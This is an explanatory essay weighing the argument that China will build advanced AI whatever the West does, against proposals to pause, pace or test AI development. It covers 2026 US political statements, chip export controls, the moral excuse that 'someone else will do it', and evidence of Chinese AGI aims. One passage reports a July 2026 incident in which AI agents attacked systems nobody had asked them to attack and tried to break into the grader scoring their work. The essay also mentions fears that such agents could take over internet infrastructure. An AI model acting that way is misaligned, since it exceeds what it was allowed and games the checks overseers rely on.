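# "China will build it anyway": should the claim decide Western AI policy?

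## The claim and the decisions it is used to settle

The inevitability claim is that China will build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) whatever Western countries do. People usually make it to oppose a limit, such as a halt to AI development, a slower pace, or a test that developers must pass before they release a product. They reason that if China goes ahead regardless, Western restraint removes little of the danger and gives a rival government a military and economic advantage. The argument comes mostly from the United States, home to most of the leading developers, and in September 2026 it became Washington's main reply to a call for caution from inside the industry.

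### September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). Under his proposal, which he calls pacing, AI companies would keep training models but take long enough over each one for safety work to keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed with him.

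The next day, a reporter asked President Trump at his golf resort in Ireland whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins," according to the Associated Press article *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He acknowledged that "guardrails" were possible but named none. The decision he faced was whether his administration should check AI development at all.

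Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, used the China argument against two other policies. On CNN that Sunday he warned that China "will overlap" the United States if the government starts to regulate (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). By Tuesday he was arguing against a moratorium, which Amodei had expressly ruled out, saying "We will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). Yet he told the same reporters that companies wanting to slow down should do so, and that the country needs independent auditors. It is odd to apply the China argument only to a slowdown ordered by Congress, since China gains the same months if companies choose to slow down. A defender of Johnson could reply that a company can reverse its decision in a week, which Congress cannot do.

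Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." Bloomberg, in *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*, took him to be addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes. When a congressman asked him about AI safety a week later, Bessent talked mainly about legal liability. He said the labs "would like to all slow down" but were also asking for a waiver, which he thought Congress should refuse. FedScoop, in *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, describes Amodei's request as narrower, a waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations. In his testimony, Bessent cited China as a reason to build more open-source models in America and to keep advanced chips out of other countries' hands.

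Amodei uses the China argument himself. He proposes a slowdown on the condition that it does not let Beijing overtake the US and its allies, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He and the White House agree that a halt would be a mistake, but disagree about how much slowing an American lead allows.

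Some Chinese commentators make the same argument about American firms. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua told the state-run newspaper Global Times that "no company will actually slow down" and that American firms want others to slow while they themselves keep going. The experts Qi (2026) interviewed for *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* regarded Amodei and his critics in Washington as two parts of one effort to contain China.

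By the end of the month, the argument had blocked some measures but not others. After a summit with President Xi Jinping, Trump said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". But the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Three days later, Trump and the heads of several American technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which each company brings in an outside auditor. At the signing, he described the contest as one with "a winner and a loser", according to IANS in *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

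### Who builds frontier AI, and with what

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the United States, the main developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Their best-known Chinese counterparts are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The leading American companies mostly sell access to their best models over the internet and keep the models private. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. JPMorgan analysts, whom Qi quotes, judged that this summer's Chinese releases "landed close to the US capability frontier" at a much lower running cost.

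Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for months. The computing power used to train and run models is usually called compute. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that most developers want. Government export controls limit the sale or rental of such chips abroad, and the sale of the machines that make them. The US government introduced its first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. Officials concentrate on chips partly because they are physical objects that an inspector can count. Ideas are harder to control because they spread through published papers, engineers who change jobs, and distillation, which is the training of one model on another model's outputs. At the same hearing, Bessent called distillation "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with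 China*.

A lead is the number of months by which one country's best models are ahead of another's, and the figure means little until the speaker names the measure. On 26 September, Trump put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" without naming a measure. Ten days earlier, Qi had cited Stanford University's AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Both statements can be true, because a percentage compares scores on the same day, whereas a lead in months is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current score. Where scores are bunched together, a small difference can take a long time to close. Neither number covers models that a company has built but not released, or how widely a country's businesses and armed forces use AI.

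How much a lead of a given number of months matters also depends on how fast AI is advancing. A six-month lead is one generation of models if developers release a new generation every six months, but two if they release one every three months. This is one reason recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors, comes up so often in arguments about China. Amodei writes that it has begun across the industry and that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026.

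Such progress might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most cognitive work, or to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds them. On the day of the September accord, Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so later federal documents may use the term for an ordinary chatbot.

Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot correct. It differs from misuse, where the system does what a malicious person asks. Amodei's main example is an incident in July 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to break into the "grader" scoring their work. The damage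 was small, and people regained control. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaves no better could take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

This danger complicates any argument about who gets there first. Fear of a Chinese lead gives the United States a reason to hurry, but fear of losing control gives every developer a reason to take more time, and an American system that escapes correction is no safer for being American. Amodei answers that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Anyone who trusts American developers more than Chinese ones on those points has a reason to want the Americans ahead, though a weaker one if staying ahead leaves them no time for these precautions.

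### Six decisions

People bring the claim to at least six different decisions, and different institutions take them.

| Decision | Who takes it | What people conclude from the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Halting frontier development | Congress, or several governments by treaty | Do not stop, because China would take the lead |
| Pacing | Developers, or Congress | Do not slow at all, or slow only as far as the lead allows |
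| Testing before release | Federal government, European Union | Keep tests light or voluntary |
| State-level AI laws | State legislatures, unless Congress overrides them | Replace them with one light national rule |
| Public funding | Congress | Pay for a national programme |
| Chip exports | US Commerce Department, with the Dutch and Japanese governments | Withhold chips to keep China behind; or sell them, since China will make its own |

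The last row contains a contradiction. Someone who literally believed that China will build advanced AI whatever the West does would expect little from withholding chips. Yet Bessent, who warns of China winning, told Congress that denying other countries advanced chips is "very important", so he must think that Western choices affect when China gets there or how good its systems are. By contrast, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls a failure in May 2025 and said that they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own products. Nvidia earns money from the sales that the controls restrict.

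The argument over a halt dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on AI. Its signatories asked all developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, replied that a six-month pause would benefit China. Others opposed the pause for reasons unrelated to China. Amodei thinks it "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. That objection stopped applying as models improved, and he now wants the extra time. Schmidt's objection did not depend on what the models could do, so Johnson could still make it in 2026.

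In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, used the argument to call for government spending. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, with multi-year government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority for the project in defence supply. This went much further than Schmidt had, since one can believe that a pause would help China without believing that the state should finance a race.

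In 2025, people used the claim mainly to argue against regulation. Trump began his term in January by cancelling President Biden's order requiring developers to report on safety. That same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American investors with a cheap and capable model. In May, Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing, arguing that America would beat China by innovating, not by adopting "European style regulations". Altman, who had asked the Senate for a licensing agency two years earlier, told senators at the hearing that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead.

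Lobbyists then used the argument against state AI laws, which many states were writing. One lobbyist, quoted in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), said in support of a ten-year ban on such laws, "A fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down." The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1, so appeals to China do not always succeed.

Three weeks after that vote, in July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". The plan's first sentence describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance", and the plan compares the contest to the space race. It recommends, among other things, cutting red tape and removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal safety guidance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since extended the reasoning to weapons, saying that the risks of moving too slowly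 "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, object that the AI contest, unlike the space race, has no endpoint like the Moon landing. They think a lead in AI is worth having, but that rivals copy advances quickly and that governments may create the race they fear by treating every investment as a move in one. They acknowledge that a lead might last in one case, recursive self-improvement, but they doubt it because returns to research usually diminish and chips and electricity would still limit growth. They wrote in May 2026. If Amodei is right, self-improvement has started since then, which strengthens the case for racing. It is still unclear whether its gains will compound for the leader or soon spread to everyone else.

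By the summer of 2026 the claim had reached local planning disputes. In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In late August, Trump warned that public opposition to data centres could give China the upper hand.

### Which West

The claim treats "the West" as a single actor that either proceeds or holds back. The United States hosts most frontier developers, and its government can influence them through contracts, legislation and export law. Britain and the European Union mainly regulate and buy AI, although Google DeepMind, owned by the American company Alphabet, is based in London, and Mistral builds its own models in Paris. Even so, neither Britain nor the EU could stop frontier development by restraining companies at home.

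A European politician who rejects a rule because China will build AI anyway is therefore making a smaller decision than Trump was. Since August 2025, companies that offer new general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, and the makers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. Britain relies on its AI Security Institute, which tests models with the developers' cooperation. Measures like these can delay a product's arrival in Europe, but they slow the development of frontier models only if American companies change how they build models for everyone to keep European customers.

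Europe has more influence over China's programme through chipmaking machinery. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China.

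## Separating the claim into parts that can be checked

Anyone who supports bans like the Dutch one while warning that China will build AI anyway must mean something weaker than the literal claim. Writing out the argument makes it easier to see how weak the claim can be and still count against a slowdown.

### Four premises and a conclusion

1. China wants advanced AI.
2. China can build it.
3. China's pace does not depend on Western choices.
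4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the added risk of Western haste.
5. So the West should not slow down.

The conclusion needs all four premises. It fails if China does not want the kind of AI that worries people. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, judged in early 2025 that Chinese leaders cared mostly about specific applications. A country that wants better factory software has no special reason to rush to superintelligence just because Americans pause. If China does want superintelligence but lacks the chips, the West can slow down without being overtaken for as long as the shortage lasts.

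The premise about pace can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose American models are eight months ahead of Chinese ones on some agreed test, and American developers then slow down enough to lose twelve months. If Chinese developers carry on as before, China ends up four months ahead. But Chinese developers also learn from American papers and models. If every two months of American delay delays them by one month, they lose six months, and the United States keeps a two-month lead.

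Chinese leaders might also see an American slowdown as an opening and spend more, which would make the premise false but strengthen the argument for racing. Or they might be hurrying mainly because America is. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes a feedback loop in which American talk of a winner-take-all contest gives China a reason to speed up, and China's acceleration then seems to confirm the talk. As evidence of how China responds to pressure, she points out that after the American chip controls, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and announced a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund. But this was China's third such round of investment in a decade, so some of the money would probably have come anyway. A reaction to trade restrictions is also weak evidence of how Beijing would react if American developers slowed down.

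Someone can accept the claim about China's aims, abilities and pace and still want the West to slow down, because they think rushing is more dangerous than falling behind. Katja Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that, in the extreme case where misaligned AI means near-certain death, a rival's programme is no reason to build it first.

The premise about a Chinese lead also combines several claims, which Mateusz separates: that AI could in principle let one superpower dominate the world; that it would be good for that superpower to be the United States; that the United States can build such a system soon enough to justify the cost; and that trying to build it is still America's best option once rivals have reacted. People usually argue about the last claim and take the others for granted. But an AI system might be able to wreck a society without being able to bring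 victory to the country that built it. Rushing to build it would then be just as dangerous, with most of the benefit gone.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't rule out every slowdown. A slowdown shorter than the American lead would not put China ahead, which is why Amodei can take the Chinese threat seriously and still propose pacing. Someone who opposes any slowdown also has to argue that the lead is too small or too uncertain for the US to give up any of it, or that a shorter lead is itself dangerous. Either claim may be true, but it needs its own evidence.

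### What "will build it anyway" can mean

The mildest version of the claim is that China will build the technology eventually. This is a good reason not to rely entirely on a permanent ban that only Western countries observe, since they would one day face the technology unprepared. But it is no reason to reject a six-month delay. Even if China gets there eventually, Western developers could spend those months on tests, and China itself could get there six months later than it otherwise would. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI often treat such delays as worthless unless they last forever, though she admits this may be unfair.

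A forecast with a date can support more policy conclusions. Suppose that by the end of 2028 China will have AI agents that can break into power grids, whatever the West does. Then electricity companies need to repair their software by that date, and a slowdown that delayed the AI tools they need to do it would be a mistake. A useful forecast also has to name the capability, because "advanced AI" could mean anything from a good chatbot to superintelligence.

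Most politicians who make the claim seem to mean that China will build it before the West does. That could justify rejecting a two-year halt when the West's lead is one year, but not rejecting every delay. Trump has put the American lead at a year to eighteen months. If that is right, the United States would still be ahead after a six-month delay, even if Chinese developers kept going at full speed.

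For the claim to decide policy, arriving second also has to matter. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that it usually doesn't. Edison got rich from electricity, but every developed country now has it and the balance of power did not change. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or does not. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where the country behind has a slightly worse version. His exception is AI that improves itself so fast that a six-month lead turns overnight into fusion power and starships. He was sceptical of this, partly because compute limits progress, but he was writing before GPT-5. AI now does much of the work of AI research, so the exception deserves more weight than he gave it, though it still requires a sudden jump and not just faster progress. Alexander adds that such a jump would leave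 no time to correct the system between versions. Anyone who relies on this scenario to show that coming second is fatal should therefore also be very worried about loss of control.

Other people are concerned less with timing than with care, and mean that China will build AI with too few precautions. If they are right, that is a reason to keep more careful developers ahead, provided those developers stay careful while hurrying. It could equally support sharing safety techniques with Chinese companies, since careless developers have the most to gain from them. However, evidence that a laboratory is careless doesn't show that it is fast, because it can skip safety tests and still be two years behind.

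These meanings are easy to swap in the middle of an argument. Few people doubt that China will build very capable AI eventually, so a speaker can defend that claim and then draw a conclusion that follows only if China builds it first. Asking "by when, and ahead of whom?" usually reveals the switch.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

The claim also has a moral form, which politicians used long before anyone worried about Chinese AI. In July 2002 Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, said that stopping Britain's defence industry from operating would mean that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* spells out the reasoning that the result people object to will happen anyway, so there is no point in criticising whoever causes it.

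Philosophers have mostly studied this excuse through individuals. In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), Bernard Williams imagines George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says the research will continue without him, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who would probably push the research faster. George would therefore slow the research by taking the job. Grace has heard a similar argument for working at AI companies, where cautious people might encourage safer choices.

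A utilitarian would say George should take the job, because utilitarianism judges an act by how much good or harm results overall. On this view, he is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, which Williams calls negative responsibility. Williams thinks the advice is wrong. George may have built his life partly around opposing these weapons, and Williams calls it "an attack on his integrity" to demand that he give up that commitment because other people's plans have changed which choice has the best results.

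Williams thinks integrity can be outweighed. In his companion example, an army captain invites Jim, a traveller, to shoot one of twenty captives. If Jim refuses, a soldier, Pedro, will shoot all twenty. Williams argues that Jim's refusal would not *make* Pedro shoot, and that a captain who told Jim "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying. By the same reasoning, Beijing would be responsible for whatever it built during a Western pause. Yet Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot.

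A Western government's choice resembles Jim's in that many lives may depend on it, and its citizens would suffer the consequences if it refused on principle. But Jim knows what Pedro will do, because Williams wrote the story that way, while no Western government knows what China would do during an American slowdown. Jim's reason for shooting would be much weaker if Pedro might put down his gun.

Jonathan Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 paper, examines the same excuse. Glover judges acts by their results, so he cannot dismiss the excuse by appealing to integrity. But he points out that it would permit even working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber, since there is always somebody else who would do the job.

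One of Glover's replies, about partial effects, imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl, which holds a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, even though none has noticeably harmed any one person. He calls this the principle of divisibility. It does not apply to sharp thresholds such as elections, where a vote that leaves the winner unchanged has no direct effect on the result.

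Frontier AI could fit either pattern. If each more capable model adds a little danger, a company that slows down removes its share, however small. But if the danger comes all at once when any developer passes some threshold, a company that lets a competitor pass it first may change little except when the danger arrives.

Glover also looks for effects beyond the job itself. A scientist who refuses weapons work on principle can do more useful research, can criticise such work without seeming a hypocrite, and may make it slightly less respectable among colleagues. Small acts sometimes feed a spiral, as in a run on a currency, where each sale lowers confidence and prompts more sales. When Altman and Musk publicly agreed with Amodei in September, they may have made it easier for other American companies to slow down. But Ma Jihua told the Global Times that no company would actually do so.

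These side effects can be too small to matter, and Glover does not ask anyone to ignore what rivals will do. He rejects the test "what if everyone did that?" partly because it could lead a country in a nuclear standoff to disarm, on the grounds that it would be good if every country did, and then be destroyed because it was the only one that had. He also criticises people who keep their own hands clean while others suffer the consequences. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, summarises his position as the view that an act isn't wrong if it really makes no difference. On this view, the moral argument depends on the factual question of whether Western restraint would really change nothing.

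Western restraint could change when AI is built, even if China builds it anyway. In Williams's story a replacement chemist is waiting for the job, but "someone else" may take years to appear. Grace gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but it was 1939 before others made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug. In 1930 alone, bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans. People who want faster AI can fairly use the same example, because people also die when a useful technology is delayed.

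Restraint could also change the number of programmes. If George turns down the job, the laboratory still employs one chemist. But if China's pace really is independent of the West, American developers who press on add a second programme rather than replacing the Chinese one. If each programme had a one-in-ten chance of ending in loss of control, independently of the other, one programme would carry a risk of 10 percent and two a risk of 19 percent. Supporters of racing can answer that the chances are not independent, because a careful leader could use its lead to defend against a careless follower. That may be right, but it is an argument that American AI would do some good. The argument that someone else will build it anyway is supposed to show that American AI would do no extra harm, and it fails if a second programme adds to the risk.

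### Whether technology arrives whatever anyone chooses

A broader version of the claim leaves China out. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that eventually reaches the valley floor, whatever barriers people put in its way. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and it ends with a job advertisement for software engineers.

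Their main evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886, without knowing of each other's work. Hans von Ohain reportedly first ran his jet engine in Germany in March 1937, a month before Frank Whittle ran his in Britain. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and that single ones needed special explanation. Barnett and his co-authors add that the Spanish who reached Mexico in 1519 found irrigation, street grids, tax officials and standing armies, although Europe and Mexico had developed separately for more than ten thousand years.

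This is good evidence that single inventors rarely matter much. If Bell had given up, the world would still have had Gray's telephone, and a lone AI company that stops work should expect a competitor to build what it would have built. The evidence is weaker for governments, because no government was trying to prevent aluminium smelting, jet engines or telephones. The essay's AI example suggests how a government might cause a delay. The essay uses Nvidia's revenue to infer that enough compute to train GPT-4 existed only from about 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. If models are built soon after there are enough chips to train them, whoever controls the supply of chips has some control over when the models are built.

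Barnett and colleagues discuss past attempts to hold technologies back. In the early nineteenth century Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and smugglers took the designs abroad anyway. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and the effort collapsed within five years. They accept that regulation slowed nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal, oil and gas do much the same job. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, so states kept building them. Human cloning, they argue, would take decades to bring any competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. They conclude that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages, and they think AI does.

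They also concede that delay may be possible. They are therefore defending eventual arrival, the meaning that counts least against a temporary slowdown. Their upper limit for the encryption controls, five years, is longer than the time since OpenAI released GPT-4. Inevitability alone is also no reason to hurry, so they need a separate argument that full automation would bring abundance and longer lives. Keller, who also believes in a kind of technological determinism, disputes that argument in *Water Above the Ocean*, arguing that once governments no longer depend on their citizens' work, nothing guarantees those citizens good lives.

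Grace had already replied to the general idea in 2022 by listing valuable technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A bacteria killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own work. The list also includes nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and the genetic alteration of humans. Even without a formal agreement, countries with very different cultures have been similarly cautious about altering human genes, and China imprisoned a man who had edited the genes of babies.

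Grace's examples show that large economic value does not make a technology unstoppable. They are less convincing about a technology that could give a country power over a rival, since no country feared that an enemy would get the strep vaccine first. Nuclear and biological weapons, which she also lists, are more comparable, but she wonders whether some of them just aren't very useful. The disagreement therefore depends on whether AI offers the quick, overwhelming advantage that the Mechanize essay describes, and whether anyone can know this beforehand. If people decide only after a technology has been held back that its advantages were too slow to count, as with cloning, then no such technology could ever be a counterexample to the claim.

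Two other critics doubt that human choice is as weak as the stream metaphor implies. Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can choose which technologies to advance first even if they cannot stop all of them. Kulveit accepts in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that humanity coordinates poorly today but objects to treating this as permanent, since a civilisation that learned to coordinate better could choose its own path. That objection is fair against a theory about the whole future of civilisation, but it helps less with a decision due next year, when the US and China will have roughly the institutions they have now.

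### A question for each premise

1. **China wants it.** What are Chinese leaders and companies trying to build, and would they still want it if American companies were not racing?
2. **China can build it.** How capable a system could China build with the chips, electricity and engineers it can get, and by what date?
3. **Its pace is independent.** If American developers lost six months, how many months would Chinese developers lose or gain?
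4. **A Chinese lead would be worse.** How much harm would a Chinese lead of a stated length do, and how much does Western haste add to the risk of loss of control?
5. **So the West should not slow down.** Is the proposed slowdown longer than the current lead, and on which measure?

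## Checking what China is trying to build

Quotations can support almost any answer to the first question on that list. Chinese leaders talk about AI constantly, and readers who expect a race to superintelligence can find plenty of support in their speeches, as can readers who expect caution. It helps to decide in advance how much each kind of evidence should count.

### Weighing evidence of intent

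Speeches are the weakest evidence, because a leader can promise to win in AI, or to keep it safe, without committing anyone to anything. Plans count for more in China than in most countries, since provincial leaders' promotions can depend on carrying them out. But a long plan can mention an aim without giving it any priority. Budgets help show which aims have priority, because money spent on one cannot go to another. The use of compute is more specific evidence still. A government that gathers a hundred thousand advanced chips in one place is probably training very large models, while one that rents them out cheaply to small factories probably has a different aim.

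Decisions that required a government or company to give something up are better evidence than any of these. An example would be a safety rule that delays the country's own products by months. Such decisions are rare, and outsiders often learn of them late.

Statements of ambition and statements of caution have to meet the same standard of evidence. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, to "win the advantage" in AI. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". Both statements were easy to make, yet people who fear a race tend to quote the first, and people who want a treaty tend to quote the second.

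### What the plans contain

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a policy called "AI Plus" for spreading AI through science, industry, consumer products and government. Its numerical targets are for adoption. AI devices, agents and similar applications should reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The goal for 2035 is a nationwide "smart economy and smart society", as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put it in an August 2026 speech. China could meet all of these targets with models well behind the frontier.

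The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy up to 2030, followed in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short expert comments from a Stanford project, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. Most concern practical matters such as computing networks, Chinese-made chips, training data and the use of AI in existing industries.

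The plan encourages work on AI agents, robots and groups of cooperating AI systems. A more ambitious clause then calls for the country to explore development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, translated this as "general artificial intelligence" and noted that it takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. The government's work report, published the same month, sets goals for a single year and doesn't mention the subject.

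### One phrase, two translations

*Tongyong* can mean "general" or "general-purpose". According to a translator's note from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the full phrase can be translated as either "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "general-purpose AI". The translator chose the second for that document. The choice matters because a general-purpose model may be only a chatbot that can answer questions about both law and cooking, which falls far short of AGI.

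The DigiChina experts disagree about the clause. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society translates it as a call to explore AGI. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the forum, prefers "general-purpose AI" because, she says, the Chinese term describes how widely a tool can be used, while American definitions of AGI compare a machine with a human mind. She also thinks that "pathways" suggests a distant goal, and that officials put the goal in the five-year plan but not the one-year report because they don't consider it pressing. In her view, Beijing has told researchers that AGI is worth pursuing but told companies not to make it their whole strategy.

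On LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and argued for reading it as "general-purpose". The poster conceded that this "certainly changes things", but later added that a five-year plan commits state resources in a way the 2017 document did not.

In some cases, the meaning of the phrase is clear from context. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which is backed by the city and two national ministries, has the job of building agents with humans' core cognitive abilities, and that is AGI by most definitions. When the industry ministry contrasts "general" large models with industry-specific ones, it must mean general-purpose. The clause in the five-year plan is harder to interpret. Chinese companies already sell general-purpose chatbots, so it would be odd to tell the country to explore paths towards them. The drafters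 probably had something more advanced in mind, but they didn't specify how much more advanced.

### The case that AGI is a state priority

Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) makes the fullest case that the Chinese state is pursuing AGI. He wrote it for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, five months before the new five-year plan. Johnson traces the goal from the 2017 AI plan, which listed general AI among its research topics, through Xi's 2018 call for scientists to explore uncharted parts of the field, to the founding of the Beijing institute in 2020. In 2023 the Beijing city government issued measures to pool compute, fund research on large models and explore "new paths toward AGI". Shanghai followed in April 2025 with a programme that divides AGI into branches such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

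Johnson argues that Beijing has reason to pursue both AGI and applications. In his view, it needs widespread use of AI to produce growth and keep the Party legitimate, and it needs frontier research so that no foreign government can cut China off from the most powerful systems. He also argues that each helps fund the other. If he is right, a target for AI adoption doesn't show that Chinese leaders lack interest in AGI, just as selling office software doesn't show that Microsoft lacks interest in it.

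That is a good argument against reading too much into AI Plus, but some of his positive evidence depends on the disputed translation. He counts a December 2023 competition in Inner Mongolia, which drew more than 120 enterprises, as an AGI initiative, but a contest among businesses for innovative applications sounds more like it was about general-purpose AI. The passages he quotes from AI Plus are about scientific models, agents and "AI-native" companies, and none contains the disputed phrase.

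In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) of CSET look at what state institutions are building. They describe AGI as a goal shared by DeepSeek, other Chinese companies and institutes, and the national government. Their example is Wuhan, an inland city where the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology company Huawei announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" in 2021. Peking University opened an institute in the same district the next year. Its researchers are building a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people that takes in data from individuals, groups and public services. City officials could use it to test policies and monitor crowd movements. The scientists in charge also expect that an AI that starts with values from its designers and learns from a realistic environment will become more generally intelligent than one that only reads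 text. China's main science-funding body included such simulations in its January 2025 guide for AGI research.

This is better evidence than a slogan, because the state has paid for buildings, staff and computers, but the computing power is modest. Wuhan's AI Computing Center reached 400 petaflops in September 2024. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, roughly what one Nvidia H100 chip manages at the precision developers commonly use for training. The centre is therefore equivalent to about 400 such chips, if its operators measure at the same precision. All the city's computing centres together were projected to reach 30 exaflops in 2025, or about 30,000 chips, which Hannas and colleagues describe as the highest concentration in any Chinese city. By then, American companies were building clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. Hannas and colleagues would reply that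 the Wuhan scientists hope to reach AGI with less data and compute, so a small cluster doesn't prove that their ambition is small. It does suggest that the state had not yet invested heavily in the idea.

An earlier CSET study checked the claim against Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most were about routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that could lead to AGI, and the study concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI are genuine. It traces those claims to leading scientists and the government's 2017 plan, so it too depends partly on the disputed translation. The papers show that the research exists, but not how much priority the government gives it.

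### The case that applications come first

The opposite view is that Americans are projecting their own race onto China. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* calls the story of a two-country race to AGI "powerful, yet misleading" and says that Chinese strategy puts long-term development first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Chinese developers are competing to make models cheaper to run, to win users around the world by giving models away, and to put AI into phones, cars and robots. They also want world-class models, but with a few exceptions they talk less about AGI as a turning point in history.

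Some of this restraint is forced. American chip controls and smaller budgets keep Chinese companies from matching American spending on compute, and a company that can't buy more chips has good reason to praise efficiency. If chips became plentiful, some of the restraint might disappear. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant who also contributed to the DigiChina forum, reads the five-year plan as an attempt to get more out of scarce hardware by sending work to underused data centres and stopping local officials from building wasteful ones. Triolo notes that the plan also includes exploring "ultra-large" computing clusters, the item that someone planning for AGI would most want.

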